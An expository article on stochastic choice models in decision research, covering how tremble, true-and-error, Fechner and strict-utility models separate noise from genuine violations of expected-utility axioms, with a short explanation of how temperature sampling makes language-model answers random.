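# Stochastic Choice Models: Separating Noise from Genuine Inconsistency in People and Language Models

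## Why repeated choices differ, and why that complicates tests of rationality

Stochastic choice models give the probability that a chooser will take each available option. Psychologists and economists developed them because people facing the same options can choose differently from one occasion to the next, and this variation makes it harder to test whether their choices obey the axioms of rational choice theory. A choice that breaks an axiom may be a slip or may come from an inconsistent preference, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which. The same problem arises for language models because they usually pick their answers partly at random.

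### How often people switch

In a typical experiment, people choose between two gambles, answer other questions, and later see the first pair again. *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (Camerer, 1989) used such a repeat while comparing rival theories of risky choice. Camerer gave MBA students at Wharton 13 pairs of gambles, one per page, with one pair repeated from an earlier page. One pair, for instance, offered a 60 percent chance of $5 or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $10 and a 40 percent chance of $5. Of 348 students, 31.6 percent switched their choice when they saw the repeated pair. Choosing at random would have produced a 50 percent switching rate, and Camerer called the result "distressingly close" to that. Students who played one of their gambles for real money were no more consistent than students who played none.

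Students switched more often when more pairs separated the two presentations. When the repeat came on the next page, 13.3 percent switched, though this group had only 30 students. With four to seven other pairs in between, the rate was 33.1 percent, and with eight to eleven it was 36.2 percent. Camerer suspected poor memory was the reason. But the same pattern would appear if students who had just seen a page copied their last answer, and in that case the longer gaps give a more accurate switching rate.

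Other experiments found similar rates. Camerer cites 26.5 percent from a study by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, and Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, give 15 to 30 percent as a common range. Most experimenters shuffle the order of the questions between repeats, so Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested whether people switch because the surrounding questions change. They kept the order fixed for some repeats and changed it for others, but this made no difference. People switched in about 19 percent of comparisons in the first experiment and 24 percent in the second, where each person saw every pair twelve times.

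People change their answers mostly on hard choices. Loomes and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which 92 people made 45 choices twice. When neither gamble was plainly better, 18.4 percent of the second answers differed from the first. When one gamble was plainly better, people took the worse one in 13 cases out of 920. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found the same divide between hard and easy questions. They also asked some questions three times in a row and told people in advance that they would. Even then, 71 percent of people varied their answers, and most of these people said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge. Because the experimenters paid out on one randomly chosen round, answering "A, A, B" amounts to choosing a lottery between A and B.

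A switch may also mean that the person does not care which option they get. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, recall Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak's 1959 warning that a researcher who reads every switch as indifference will probably find indifference everywhere. In their own experiment, 308 people answered the same 15 questions in five rounds. Even allowing for indifference, only about a fifth of them obeyed the standard theory of risky choice throughout.

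Practice makes people somewhat more consistent. Nearly twice as many of Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects obeyed that theory in the last round as in the first, without any feedback. Spicer and colleagues also saw people grow more consistent, but in their first experiment people moved away from the gamble with the higher average payoff and towards the one less likely to pay the lowest prize. The two findings are compatible, since a cautious person can obey the theory and still earn less on average. John Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001) found that the noise faded for some people and not for others, so an experimenter can't rely on repetition to remove it.

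### Lotteries, expected utility and three axioms

In this literature, a lottery is a list of prizes with a probability for each. In expected utility theory, a chooser assigns a number u(x), called the utility, to each prize x. The value of a lottery with prizes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is the probability-weighted average of the utilities, p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), and the chooser takes the lottery with the higher value. Utility need not be proportional to money. Someone for whom €50 is less than twice as good as €20 will choose €20 for sure over an even chance of €50 or nothing, which is consistent with the theory.

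Transitivity, an axiom of expected utility theory, requires that a person who likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, also likes a at least as much as c. It rules out, for example, preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. The axiom applies well beyond expected utility, because any theory that gives each option a single number and picks the higher one implies it.

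Independence is more specific to expected utility. If a person prefers one lottery to another, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, should not change the preference. So someone who prefers €20 for sure to an even chance of €50 should also prefer a 10 percent chance of €20 to a 5 percent chance of €50. (The second pair is the first pair with a 90 percent chance of nothing mixed into both sides.)

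A chooser who respects dominance takes one lottery over another if it is at least as likely to reach any given amount and more likely to reach some amount. Loomes and colleagues give the example of an even chance of €20 or 5 cents, which everyone should prefer to an even chance of €20 or nothing.

### From preferences to frequencies

All three axioms are about preferences, but an experimenter observes frequencies, such as a person choosing a over b on seven occasions out of ten. Let the choice probability P(a,b) be the chance that the person picks a over b when the same question is repeated. Read literally, expected utility theory implies that P(a,b) is 1 whenever the person strictly prefers a to b, so a single switch would refute it. Hardly anyone wants to read the theory that way, but a looser reading needs an extra assumption about how preferences turn into probabilities.

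Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, distinguish a core theory from its stochastic specification. A core theory, such as expected utility, describes preferences without randomness. A stochastic specification is the assumption that turns a core theory into choice probabilities. They show that different specifications of the same core theory may lead to very different hypotheses about what people will do. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, write that without some restriction on how choices vary, testing expected utility on such data "is not possible".

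Someone with perfectly transitive preferences can still choose in cycles by mistake. Suppose a person always ranks a above b and b above c, but picks the wrong option on 15 percent of pairs, independently each time. The three pairs allow eight patterns of answers, two of which are cycles. In one, the person correctly picks a over b and b over c, then wrongly picks c over a, which has probability 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 10.8 percent. The other requires errors on the first two pairs and a correct answer on the third, which has probability 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 1.9 percent. Together they come to 12.75 percent, about half the 25 percent expected from someone with no preferences who flips a coin for every answer.

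An error rate of 15 percent is a reasonable assumption. When a pair is repeated, this chooser switches whenever exactly one of the two answers is wrong. This happens 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5 percent of the time, which is well within the range for real people.

Suppose an experimenter finds cycles in 17.65 percent of triples. One person in ten may truly prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, while the rest have transitive preferences and everyone errs on 15 percent of pairs. (A truly cyclic person with that error rate shows a cycle about 62 percent of the time.) Or everyone may have transitive preferences and err on about 23 percent of pairs. Counting cycles does not measure genuine inconsistency, meaning a departure from an axiom that remains after allowing for the assumed randomness, because both populations produce the same number of cycles and only the first is inconsistent in this sense.

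Asking every question twice helps tell the two populations apart. People switch on 25.5 percent of repeated pairs in the first population and on about 35 percent in the second. Individual patterns are more informative. With a 15 percent error rate, a transitive person shows the same cycle twice about 1 percent of the time, compared with about 38 percent for a truly cyclic person. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) used such repeats to estimate a separate error rate for each choice, allowed any person to have an intransitive pattern, and found that few people repeated one. Like the figures above, this method assumes that a mistake on one presentation doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely.

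### Three models of the noise

Decision researchers mostly use three stochastic models. In a tremble model, the chooser has a fixed chance of going against their preference, whatever the options. In a Fechner model, named after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, the probability of choosing a over b, P(a,b), rises with the difference in value between a and b, so errors are more common when the options are close in value. In a random-preference model, the chooser draws a new complete preference for each choice, always one that obeys the core theory, and follows it without error.

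Whether a researcher concludes that someone's choices violate an axiom can depend on which model of noise the researcher adopts. Suppose someone chooses €20 for sure over an even chance of €50 on 80 percent of occasions, but chooses a 10 percent chance of €20 over a 5 percent chance of €50 on only 60 percent. Under trembles, this pattern violates independence, because an expected utility maximizer with one fixed error rate would choose the safer option equally often in both pairs. It also violates independence under random preferences, because every expected utility preference that favors the safer option in the first pair also favors it in the second. Under Fechner noise, however, expected utility predicts the drop. Cutting both chances of winning to a tenth also cuts the difference in expected utility to a tenth, so the person makes more errors in the second pair. Echenique and Tserenjigmid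 show generally that a test for equal choice probabilities is fair to expected utility under random preferences but biased against it under Fechner noise.

Research on preference reversals has run into the same difficulty on a larger scale. In these experiments, people choose between a safer and a riskier bet and also state what each bet is worth to them. The percentage who choose the safer bet is higher than the percentage who price it higher, and many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences. The usual evidence was informal, and *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* objects that this "amounts to testing a stochastic model without specifying it". O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which results stable preferences could produce if choices and prices are both noisy, perhaps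 to different degrees, and people differ from one another. Even their strictest assumptions permit half of all possible combinations of the two percentages. Of 323 earlier experiments, 45 percent fell outside the permitted region, and only 20 percent did so by a statistically detectable margin.

A test that permits half of all possible results will miss many real departures from stable preferences, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that the reversals were only noise. Using data that linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, and assuming that tastes and noise are both normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80 percent of 84 groups of data. The departures no longer ran mainly in the familiar direction, as choices looked more cautious than prices in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. These rejections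 could still result from a false assumption of normality rather than unstable preferences. Researchers need evidence about the noise itself, because lax assumptions about it are compatible with nearly any behavior and strict ones may be false.

### Where the randomness in a language model comes from

In a language model, a setting called temperature controls part of the noise. The model writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each possible next token, it computes a score called a logit. The software divides all the logits by the temperature. The softmax function then turns the results into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, and the software draws the next token at random with those probabilities. Suppose the only likely answers to a question are "A" and "B", and the logit for "A" is higher by 1.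 The model answers "A" about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88 percent at 0.5, and about 62 percent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always answers "A". Two answers drawn at a temperature of 1 would disagree about 39 percent of the time, more often than Camerer's students did. Halving the temperature would reduce that to 21 percent without changing the logits.

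## Tremble models: a fixed chance of choosing wrongly

A tremble model describes all of a chooser's randomness with one number, the error rate e, which is the same for every problem. P(a,b) is 1 − e if the chooser prefers a, and e if the chooser prefers b. The transitive chooser who sometimes made cyclic choices followed this model, with e = 0.15.

*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) traces the idea to a 1971 paper on preference reversals by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who let choosing and pricing have different error rates. Later researchers simplified this to a single rate. Birnbaum thinks the word "tremble" may mislead because it suggests a slip of the hand, when people can also misread a problem or forget what they had decided.

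### Scoring theories by the answer patterns they allow

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used trembles to compare theories of risky choice. Until then, researchers usually counted the answers that fitted a theory and ignored any regularity in the rest. Hey (1999) illustrates the problem with this in *Comparing Theories*. Suppose expected utility theory allows only two patterns of answers to ten questions, all "left" or all "right". One person answers "left" once and then "right" nine times, and another alternates between the two. A simple count treats both people as failing to fit the theory, though the first is one answer away from fitting it.

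Under a tremble model, the near miss is much more probable than the alternating pattern. If someone truly prefers "right" on all ten questions and e is 0.15, the pattern with one stray answer has probability 0.15 × 0.85⁹, or about 3.5 percent. The alternating pattern requires five errors, so its probability is 0.15⁵ × 0.85⁵, or about 0.003 percent.

To score a theory, a researcher lists every pattern of answers it allows and assumes that each person truly holds one of them. If e is the chance of answering any one question wrongly, a person will give a particular pattern that differs from their true one on k of n questions with probability eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The researcher averages these probabilities over the allowed patterns, weighting each by the share of people who hold it, and then finds the shares and the value of e that make the full data set most likely. A theory that misdescribes people's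 preferences needs a large e to explain their answers. A theory that allows more patterns has more shares to adjust, so it can fit better without being closer to the truth, and the researcher has to penalize it for that when comparing theories.

Camerer and Harless applied the method to 23 data sets with several thousand choices. Four theories gave the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity. The simplest were expected value, in which people maximize their average winnings, and expected utility. The others were prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and judge outcomes as gains or losses, and "mixed fanning", in which people grow more cautious as the gambles improve over one range and less cautious over another. Camerer and Harless report that the ranking depended heavily on the gambles, with expected utility doing poorly when the two gambles in a pair had different possible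 prizes and better when they had the same ones.

The method needs only the answers a theory predicts, which is convenient but discards information. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, show that when a researcher fits a tremble model to one person, the best-fitting preferences are those that mispredict the fewest answers, and the estimate of e is the fraction they mispredict. A wrong prediction counts the same whether the options were nearly equal or far apart in value. If two utility functions predict the same answers, the model fits them equally well, even if they assign very different values to the prizes.

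### Recovering the error rate from repeated questions

If the experimenter asks a question twice, the answers reveal e even when nobody knows which option the person prefers. A trembling chooser switches when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, and it can be either one, so the switching rate s is

s = 2e(1 − e),

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2s)) / 2.

If people switch on 25 percent of repeated pairs, 1 − 2s is 0.5, its square root is about 0.707, and e is about 0.146. (The equation also has the solution 0.854, but someone with that error rate would usually choose the option they like less.) The 31.6 percent switching rate among Camerer's Wharton students implies an error rate of just under 20 percent.

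The calculation assumes that everyone has the same error rate. Suppose half of the people never err and the other half err 30 percent of the time. The average error rate is 15 percent, but only 21 percent of repeated answers differ, which the formula converts to an error rate of about 12 percent. When error rates differ between people, a calculation from pooled repeats therefore understates the average. Carbone and Hey point out that the tremble idea does not require a common rate, and a researcher with enough answers from each person can estimate e separately for each.

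### What a constant error rate rules out

In a tremble model, the error rate is the same however close the options are in value. Suppose someone errs 14.6 percent of the time and values an even chance of €50 or nothing at exactly €20. If offered €19 for sure instead of the gamble, they take the €19 14.6 percent of the time. At €21, they take the sure amount 85.4 percent of the time, and the rate is the same at €30 and €49. Even when choosing between €50 for sure and €20 for sure, they would take the €20 about one time in seven.

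People don't choose wrongly at a fixed rate. In the 1998 experiment with 92 people, the 18.4 percent switching rate on hard pairs implies an error rate of about 10 percent. But when one gamble was plainly better, people took the worse one only 1.4 percent of the time. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, call a model with a constant error rate "inadequate in most circumstances".

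### Giving each problem its own error rate

Birnbaum and Schmidt looked for intransitive people using a true-and-error model with a separate error rate for each choice. Researchers can use such models to estimate what share of people truly violate an axiom.

Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, explains the method with a marble drawn from an urn. One option pays $10, $9 or $8 depending on the marble's color, and the other always pays $8. The first option dominates, since it never pays less and usually pays more. In the example, 100 people make this choice twice. The sure $8 is chosen by 25 people the first time and 25 the second, and 20 people switch between the two, so 15 take the $8 both times. Someone who believes that nobody truly prefers the $8 must attribute the violations to a 25 percent error rate. At that rate, 37 or 38 people should switch and only about six should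 take the $8 both times.

The repeats give a better estimate. A switching rate of 20 percent implies that e is about 0.113. If v is the share of people who truly choose the $8, the share of answers for the $8 is v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e. Setting this equal to 0.25 and solving gives

v = (0.25 − e) / (1 − 2e) ≈ 0.18.

Birnbaum's results from 220 students were close to this invented case. On the same problem, 25 percent of their answers violated dominance, and he estimated that 18 percent of the students violated it systematically, with an error rate of 10 percent. A "true" preference here is only one that steadily drives a person's answers in this experiment. Birnbaum does not assume that people would still choose the $8 if someone pointed out the mistake.

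This works only if errors are independent and people keep the same true preference throughout a short session. (Preferences may change between sessions, which Birnbaum and the psychologist Michel Regenwetter came to argue about.) The assumptions are partly testable, because they imply that switches are equally common in both directions. If 20 people switched from a to b and only five from b to a, a researcher would have to reject the model.

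With two problems, the method can test independence. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, used these gambles:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 20% chance of $48, otherwise $4 | 10% chance of $96, otherwise $4 |
| Problem 2 | 80% chance of $96, otherwise $48 | 90% chance of $96, otherwise $4 |

In both problems, the safer gamble has the higher expected utility exactly when 0.2u(48) is greater than 0.1u(96) + 0.1u(4). An expected utility maximizer must therefore prefer the safer gamble in both problems or the riskier one in both.

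Researchers used to ask each problem once and compare the two kinds of mixed answer, safer-then-riskier and riskier-then-safer. If one was significantly more common, they rejected expected utility. The comparison is fair if both problems have the same error rate, because errors then produce the two mixed patterns equally often. If the error rates differ, it can lead researchers to reject the theory wrongly. Suppose everyone obeys expected utility, 80 percent truly prefer the safer gambles and 20 percent the riskier ones, and people err 5 percent of the time on Problem 1 and 30 percent on Problem 2. Then 23.5 percent of people will answer safer-then-riskier and only 8.5 percent riskier-then-safer. Birnbaum (2019), in *Bayesian and frequentist analysis of True and Error models*, writes that thousands of articles relied on this comparison, and that the problem casts doubt on some of his own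 conclusions too.

Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca instead analyzed the answers of 107 people who had faced each problem twice. On Problem 1, 24 people switched, and on Problem 2, 19 did, which the formula converts into error rates of about 13 and 10 percent. Fitting all 16 possible combinations of answers at once gave 13 and 12 percent. With error rates that low, someone who obeys expected utility has only about a 1 percent chance of answering riskier-then-safer both times, because that takes two errors on the same problem. Someone who truly has that mixed preference has about a 59 percent chance. Of the 107 people, 43 answered that way both times, and the researchers estimated that 65 percent truly held the preference, plus or minus about 11 points.

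The 65 percent figure depends on the assumptions about errors. Letting the error rate also depend on which gamble the person truly preferred lowered the estimate to 46 percent, and the two versions fit the data about equally well. Expected utility failed under both versions. Even with four adjustable error rates, it predicted that only 21 people would repeat the riskier-then-safer pattern. A single error rate for both problems fit these data nearly as well as separate ones, perhaps because the two problems are about equally complicated.

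The same approach extends to transitivity, where asking three problems twice each gives 64 possible combinations of answers. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated choosers whose error rates depended on their true preferences, then analyzed the results as if error rates and preferences were unrelated. The analysis still distinguished transitive choosers from intransitive ones, but it underestimated how common a preference pattern was if choosers with that pattern made more errors.

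Choices that look inconsistent under a single error rate can also turn out to be consistent under separate rates. The person in the earlier example chose the safer option on 80 percent of occasions, but on only 60 percent once both chances of winning were a tenth as large. With two error rates, this person may truly prefer the safer option in both pairs and err 20 percent of the time in the first and 40 percent in the second. But a true-and-error model can't explain why the second pair should produce twice as many errors, or predict the error rate for an untested pair. Both require a theory that connects errors to the options.

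### Trembles inside richer models

Researchers who do connect errors to the options often keep a small tremble as well, to allow for lapses of attention. With probability t the person picks at random, and otherwise chooses as the richer model predicts. If Q(a,b) is the richer model's probability of choosing a, then

P(a,b) = (1 − t)Q(a,b) + t/2.

Picking at random with probability t has the same effect as going against one's preference with probability t/2, because a random pick matches that preference half the time.

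Random-preference models have the clearest need for a tremble. If every preference the chooser might draw respects dominance, the chance of picking a dominated option is zero, and a single such choice refutes the model. Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, found that people do occasionally make these choices, which a tremble can account for and random preferences alone can't. The rate of dominated choices in their experiment implies a t of about 2.8 percent.

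In a Fechner model, a tremble helps instead by keeping one lapse from inflating the estimated noise. Suppose that without the tremble, the model gives someone a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a much worse option, and the person does so once while distracted. To make that choice more likely, the fit would raise the estimated noise on every other choice as well. With a 2.8 percent tremble, the chance of the bad choice is already 1.4 percent, so the lapse has little effect on the rest.

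But some people choose dominated options systematically, not through lapses. In Birnbaum's experiment, 89 of the 220 students mostly chose sure things when neither option dominated. He estimated that 45 percent of this group systematically took the dominated $8, compared with about 3 percent of the other students, and suggested that they were looking for the safe option without comparing the prizes. A model with the same small tremble rate for everyone can't account for that difference, and raising the rate would mean treating a consistent strategy as inattention.

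## Fechner and strict-utility models: more errors when options are close in value

A Fechner model turns the difference in value between two options into a choice probability:

P(a,b) = F((V(a) − V(b)) / s).

V(a) is the value of option a under the core theory, such as its expected utility. The amount of noise is s, which in the basic model is the same for every pair. The function F rises as a gets better relative to b, equals 1/2 when the two are equally good, and is symmetric, so P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1.

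The person in the tremble example values an even chance of €50 or nothing at exactly €20. Suppose €0 has a utility of 0 and €50 a utility of 1, with a power function in between that puts €20 at 0.5, and s is 0.1. If F is the logistic curve derived below, the most common choice, this person takes a sure amount over the gamble 45 percent of the time when it is €19, 55 percent when it is €21, 86 percent when it is €30 and 99 percent when it is €49. The rate rises gradually, whereas in the tremble model it jumps at €20.

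The idea comes from research on perception, where people confuse two weights or two tones more often when the two are nearly the same. *Time will tell* (2018) traces the argument to Fechner's work of 1860 and a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, applied it to risky choice. They asked people 100 questions on two occasions and used the answers to estimate expected utility and several rival theories. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, notes that Orme and Hey let each person's utilities for £10, £20 and £30 take any shape. Most people's estimated utilities implied caution throughout, but those of 30 to 40 percent implied caution over the lower prizes and risk-taking over the higher ones.

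### Deriving the logit and probit curves

F can be derived from an assumption about noise. Suppose a person's impression of each option is its value plus random noise, drawn independently for each option, and the person chooses whichever option seems better at that moment. They choose a when the noise on b minus the noise on a is less than V(a) − V(b), so F is the cumulative distribution function of that difference in noise.

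If both terms are normal with standard deviation σ, their difference is normal with standard deviation σ√2. This gives the probit model, in which F is the cumulative normal curve and s is σ√2.

The logit model comes from Gumbel noise, for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Write d for V(a) − V(b) and set s to 1. If the noise on a happens to be x, the person chooses a when the noise on b is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e⁻ᵈe⁻ˣ). Averaging this over x, using the Gumbel density e⁻ˣexp(−e⁻ˣ) and substituting t = e⁻ˣ, gives

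P(a,b) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) dt = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

For other amounts of noise, d becomes (V(a) − V(b))/s. The model is then the softmax function for two options, with s as the temperature.

### Strict utility compares ratios

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a model, now called strict utility, in which each option has a positive number v and

P(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

Dividing the top and bottom by v(a) turns this into 1 / (1 + v(b)/v(a)), which is the same as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) with d = ln v(a) − ln v(b). Strict utility is thus a logit model applied to the logarithm of v. (Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, and researchers have fitted both it and Thurstone's model to the choices of language models.)

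A difference in logarithms depends only on the ratio of the values, so the two forms make different predictions from the same values. If a is worth 2 and b is worth 1, strict utility gives a 67 percent chance of choosing a. Adding 100 to both values lowers this to 50.2 percent, while doubling both leaves it at 67 percent. A logit model that compares the original values directly, with s equal to 1, gives 73 percent. Adding 100 to both values leaves this unchanged, but doubling both raises it to 88 percent.

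The form of the model depends on what v stands for. Wilcox points out that some economists set v equal to expected utility raised to a power, so people respond to ratios of expected utility. Others set v equal to the exponential of V/s, which gives the ordinary logit model in differences. The distinction matters for the common ratio effect because cutting both chances of winning by the same factor leaves the ratio of expected utilities unchanged if winning nothing has zero utility.

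### Strong stochastic transitivity

All these models imply a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then P(a,c) must be at least as large as the larger of the two.

Since P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, V(a) ≥ V(b) ≥ V(c). The difference V(a) − V(c) is the sum of V(a) − V(b) and V(b) − V(c). Neither of these is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either. F rises with the difference and s is the same for all three pairs, so P(a,c) is at least as large as both P(a,b) and P(b,c). The same proof works with ln v in place of V.

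Under a Fechner model, someone who chooses a over b 60 percent of the time and b over c 70 percent of the time must choose a over c at least 70 percent of the time. Logit and probit both predict about 78 percent. An experimenter would need many answers to tell these two models apart, but choosing a over c only 55 percent of the time would count against both.

This makes the condition the main test of the family. A researcher can check it with three choice probabilities, without knowing V, F or s. A tremble model with transitive preferences also satisfies the condition, but a random-preference model may not. *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness* (Ryan, 2017) uses a theorem by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy to set out what else a researcher would have to check to establish expected utility with Fechner noise. Besides two technical conditions, the only addition needed is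 a version of independence for choice probabilities. For example, if two lotteries both include a 90 percent chance of nothing, replacing that with a 90 percent chance of €50 in both must not change the choice probability.

Constant noise also lets a researcher rank options that nobody has compared directly. If a person chooses a over c more often than b over c, a must be worth more than b. *Time will tell* uses such comparisons with a third option to recover preferences. The inference fails if some pairs are noisier than others, because b might lose to c more often than a does only because b and c are harder to compare.

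### Too many dominated choices

Butler and colleagues note that the basic Fechner model predicts many more choices of dominated options than people make. An option can be obviously worse even when the difference in value is small, but the model's predicted error rate depends only on the size of that difference.

In the earlier choice between an even chance of €20 or 5 cents and an even chance of €20 or nothing, the options differ in expected utility by only about 0.003 for the person who values the €50 gamble at €20. With s at 0.1, the model predicts that this person will choose the dominated option 49 percent of the time. If s were small enough to lower that figure to 1 percent, the person would almost never take the €50 gamble over €21, so the model would no longer explain why people waver on hard questions. In one analysis, Wilcox took dominated options out of the Fechner model and gave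 them a small tremble probability.

### Noise that changes with the alternative

A Fechner model can allow some options to be noisier than others, but if each option's noise is independent, it can't allow an option to be noisy against one kind of alternative and precise against another. Butler and colleagues tested this with 138 students at the University of East Anglia. All of them considered a long shot, a 25 percent chance of £40. Half also considered a 90 percent chance of £10, and the other half a 65 percent chance of £10. The students chose between each of their two bets and sure sums of £4, £6, £8 and £10, and between each bet and a 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent chance of £60. They made every choice at least three times, and one of their choices, picked at random, determined their pay.

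As the alternative improves, people choose the bet less often. The more noise there is, the more gradual this change is. Both bets faced the same alternatives, so the alternatives added the same noise to each comparison. Therefore, if the long shot is noisier than the £10 bet when the alternatives are sure sums, it should also be noisier when they are chances of £60.

Instead, the order reversed between the two sets of comparisons. Against sure sums, choices of the £10 bets fell more steeply than choices of the long shot, which would make the long shot noisier. Against chances of £60, choices of the £10 bets fell less steeply. One explanation is that people find similar options easier to compare. A 90 percent chance of £10 resembles a sure sum, while a 25 percent chance of £40 resembles a small chance of £60.

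These curves pooled everyone's answers, and a pooled curve can be flat simply because people have different tastes. Butler and colleagues therefore also measured how much less often each person chose each bet as the alternative improved. In the group with the 90 percent bet, 50 of 69 people shifted in the same direction as the pooled curves and nine in the opposite direction. In the other group, the numbers were 51 and 10. Three answers per question are too few to draw a full curve for each person, and the size of each drop also depends on whether the alternatives are close to the bet in value. The individual counts are therefore a rougher test than the curves, but they make it unlikely that pooling produced the whole pattern.

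### When more caution predicts more risk-taking

Economists often use Fechner models to measure risk aversion, but these models can get the direction of its effect on choices wrong. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) considers a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of $1 and a 10 percent chance of $60. The paper uses a standard utility function, u(m) = m¹⁻ʳ/(1 − r), or ln m when r is 1, where r measures risk aversion. Someone with r equal to 0 maximizes average winnings and prefers the gamble, which pays $6.90 on average. Anyone with r above about 0.19 prefers the $5.

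The predictions of a logit model with s equal to 1 are as follows:

| Risk aversion r | Expected utility of gamble minus that of $5 | Predicted chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% |

Once r exceeds 0.75, the model predicts that a more cautious person is more likely to take the gamble. Someone with r equal to 5 would sell it for about $1.03, yet the model predicts that they will choose it over $5 in 44 percent of cases. As r rises, the utility function flattens and all the utilities move towards zero. The differences between them become small relative to the noise, even though the person's preference for the $5, measured in money, keeps getting stronger.

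An economist could not reliably infer risk aversion from these choices, because a person who takes the gamble a third of the time could have an r of about 0.32 or of 2. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for both this utility function and the other standard one, a turning point exists for every pair in which one gamble is riskier than the other and neither dominates. The result holds for any noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. Larger prizes make the problem worse. As all the prizes in the example grow by the same factor, the turning point falls from 0.75 towards 0.19, the value of r at which the person is indifferent.

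They then estimated risk aversion from the choices of 253 Danish adults. The Fechner model gave an r of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for a model in which r itself varies at random. Among the most cautious fifth of the sample, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87, respectively. Nobody knows these people's true risk aversion, but the Fechner estimates are lower and the gap widens with caution, as the theory predicts.

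The predictions in the table assume that everyone has the same s. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reanalyzed the Danish data and found that giving each person a separate noise level brought the estimates mostly into line with those from other models. That helps when measuring risk aversion from one set of gambles, but the problem returns when predicting choices at other stakes. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, give an example in which Anne has an r of 0.8, Bob has an r of 0.3, and Anne is less noisy. When the choice is between $8 for sure and an even chance of $4 or $12, the model predicts that Anne takes the sure amount 60 percent of the time and Bob 57 percent. If all the prizes are tripled, it predicts 62 percent for Anne and 65 percent for Bob.

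Multiplying the prizes by k multiplies a person's difference in expected utility by k¹⁻ʳ, so tripling them multiplies Anne's difference by about 1.25 and Bob's by about 2.16. No matter how precise Anne is, some multiple of the prizes will make Bob the more cautious chooser. Sung and Wincelberg prove that such cases exist whatever noise each person has, even if the noise varies from pair to pair, as long as it varies smoothly.

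Keffert and Schweizer think critics have demanded too much of these models, because a more cautious person doesn't always have a stronger preference for the safer option. Suppose two gambles have the same worst prize, but one has extra risk added to its best prizes. An extremely cautious person cares almost only about the worst prize and is nearly indifferent between them, while a moderately cautious person clearly prefers the safer one. It would then be reasonable for the moderately cautious person to choose the safer gamble more often. But this defense doesn't cover a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, as in the $5 example, where the amount of money needed to make the gamble equally attractive does rise with caution.

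One of their remedies is to compare money values instead of utilities. If s is $1, someone with an r of 0.5 values the gamble at $2.80 and takes it over $5 about 10 percent of the time, while someone with an r of 5 takes it about 2 percent of the time. This fixes choices involving a sure sum, but Sung and Wincelberg show that backward predictions remain for some pairs of risky gambles. They would rather change the utility function. For example, each person's utility could be a different weighted average of the same two curves, one more cautious than the other. A cautious person who is noisy enough may still take more risks than a bold one, but the utility function no longer guarantees that there are stakes at which this happens.

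### Letting the noise depend on the pair

Wilcox proposes to keep the standard utility functions and change the noise. In his contextual utility model, the noise is proportional to the range of utilities in the pair:

P(a,b) = F((V(a) − V(b)) / (s × (u(best) − u(worst)))).

Here "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest prizes either option could pay. The idea comes from hearing experiments, in which people confused the same tones more often when the experimenter played a wider range of tones.

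In the $5 example, dividing by the range puts the utility of $1 at 0 and the utility of $60 at 1. The gamble is then worth 0.1 to everyone. The $5 is worth about 0.07 to someone with an r of 0, 0.39 at an r of 1, and 0.998 at an r of 5. With s at 0.2, the predicted chance of choosing the gamble now falls steadily as caution rises, from 54 percent at an r of 0 to 19 percent at 1 and 1 percent at 5.

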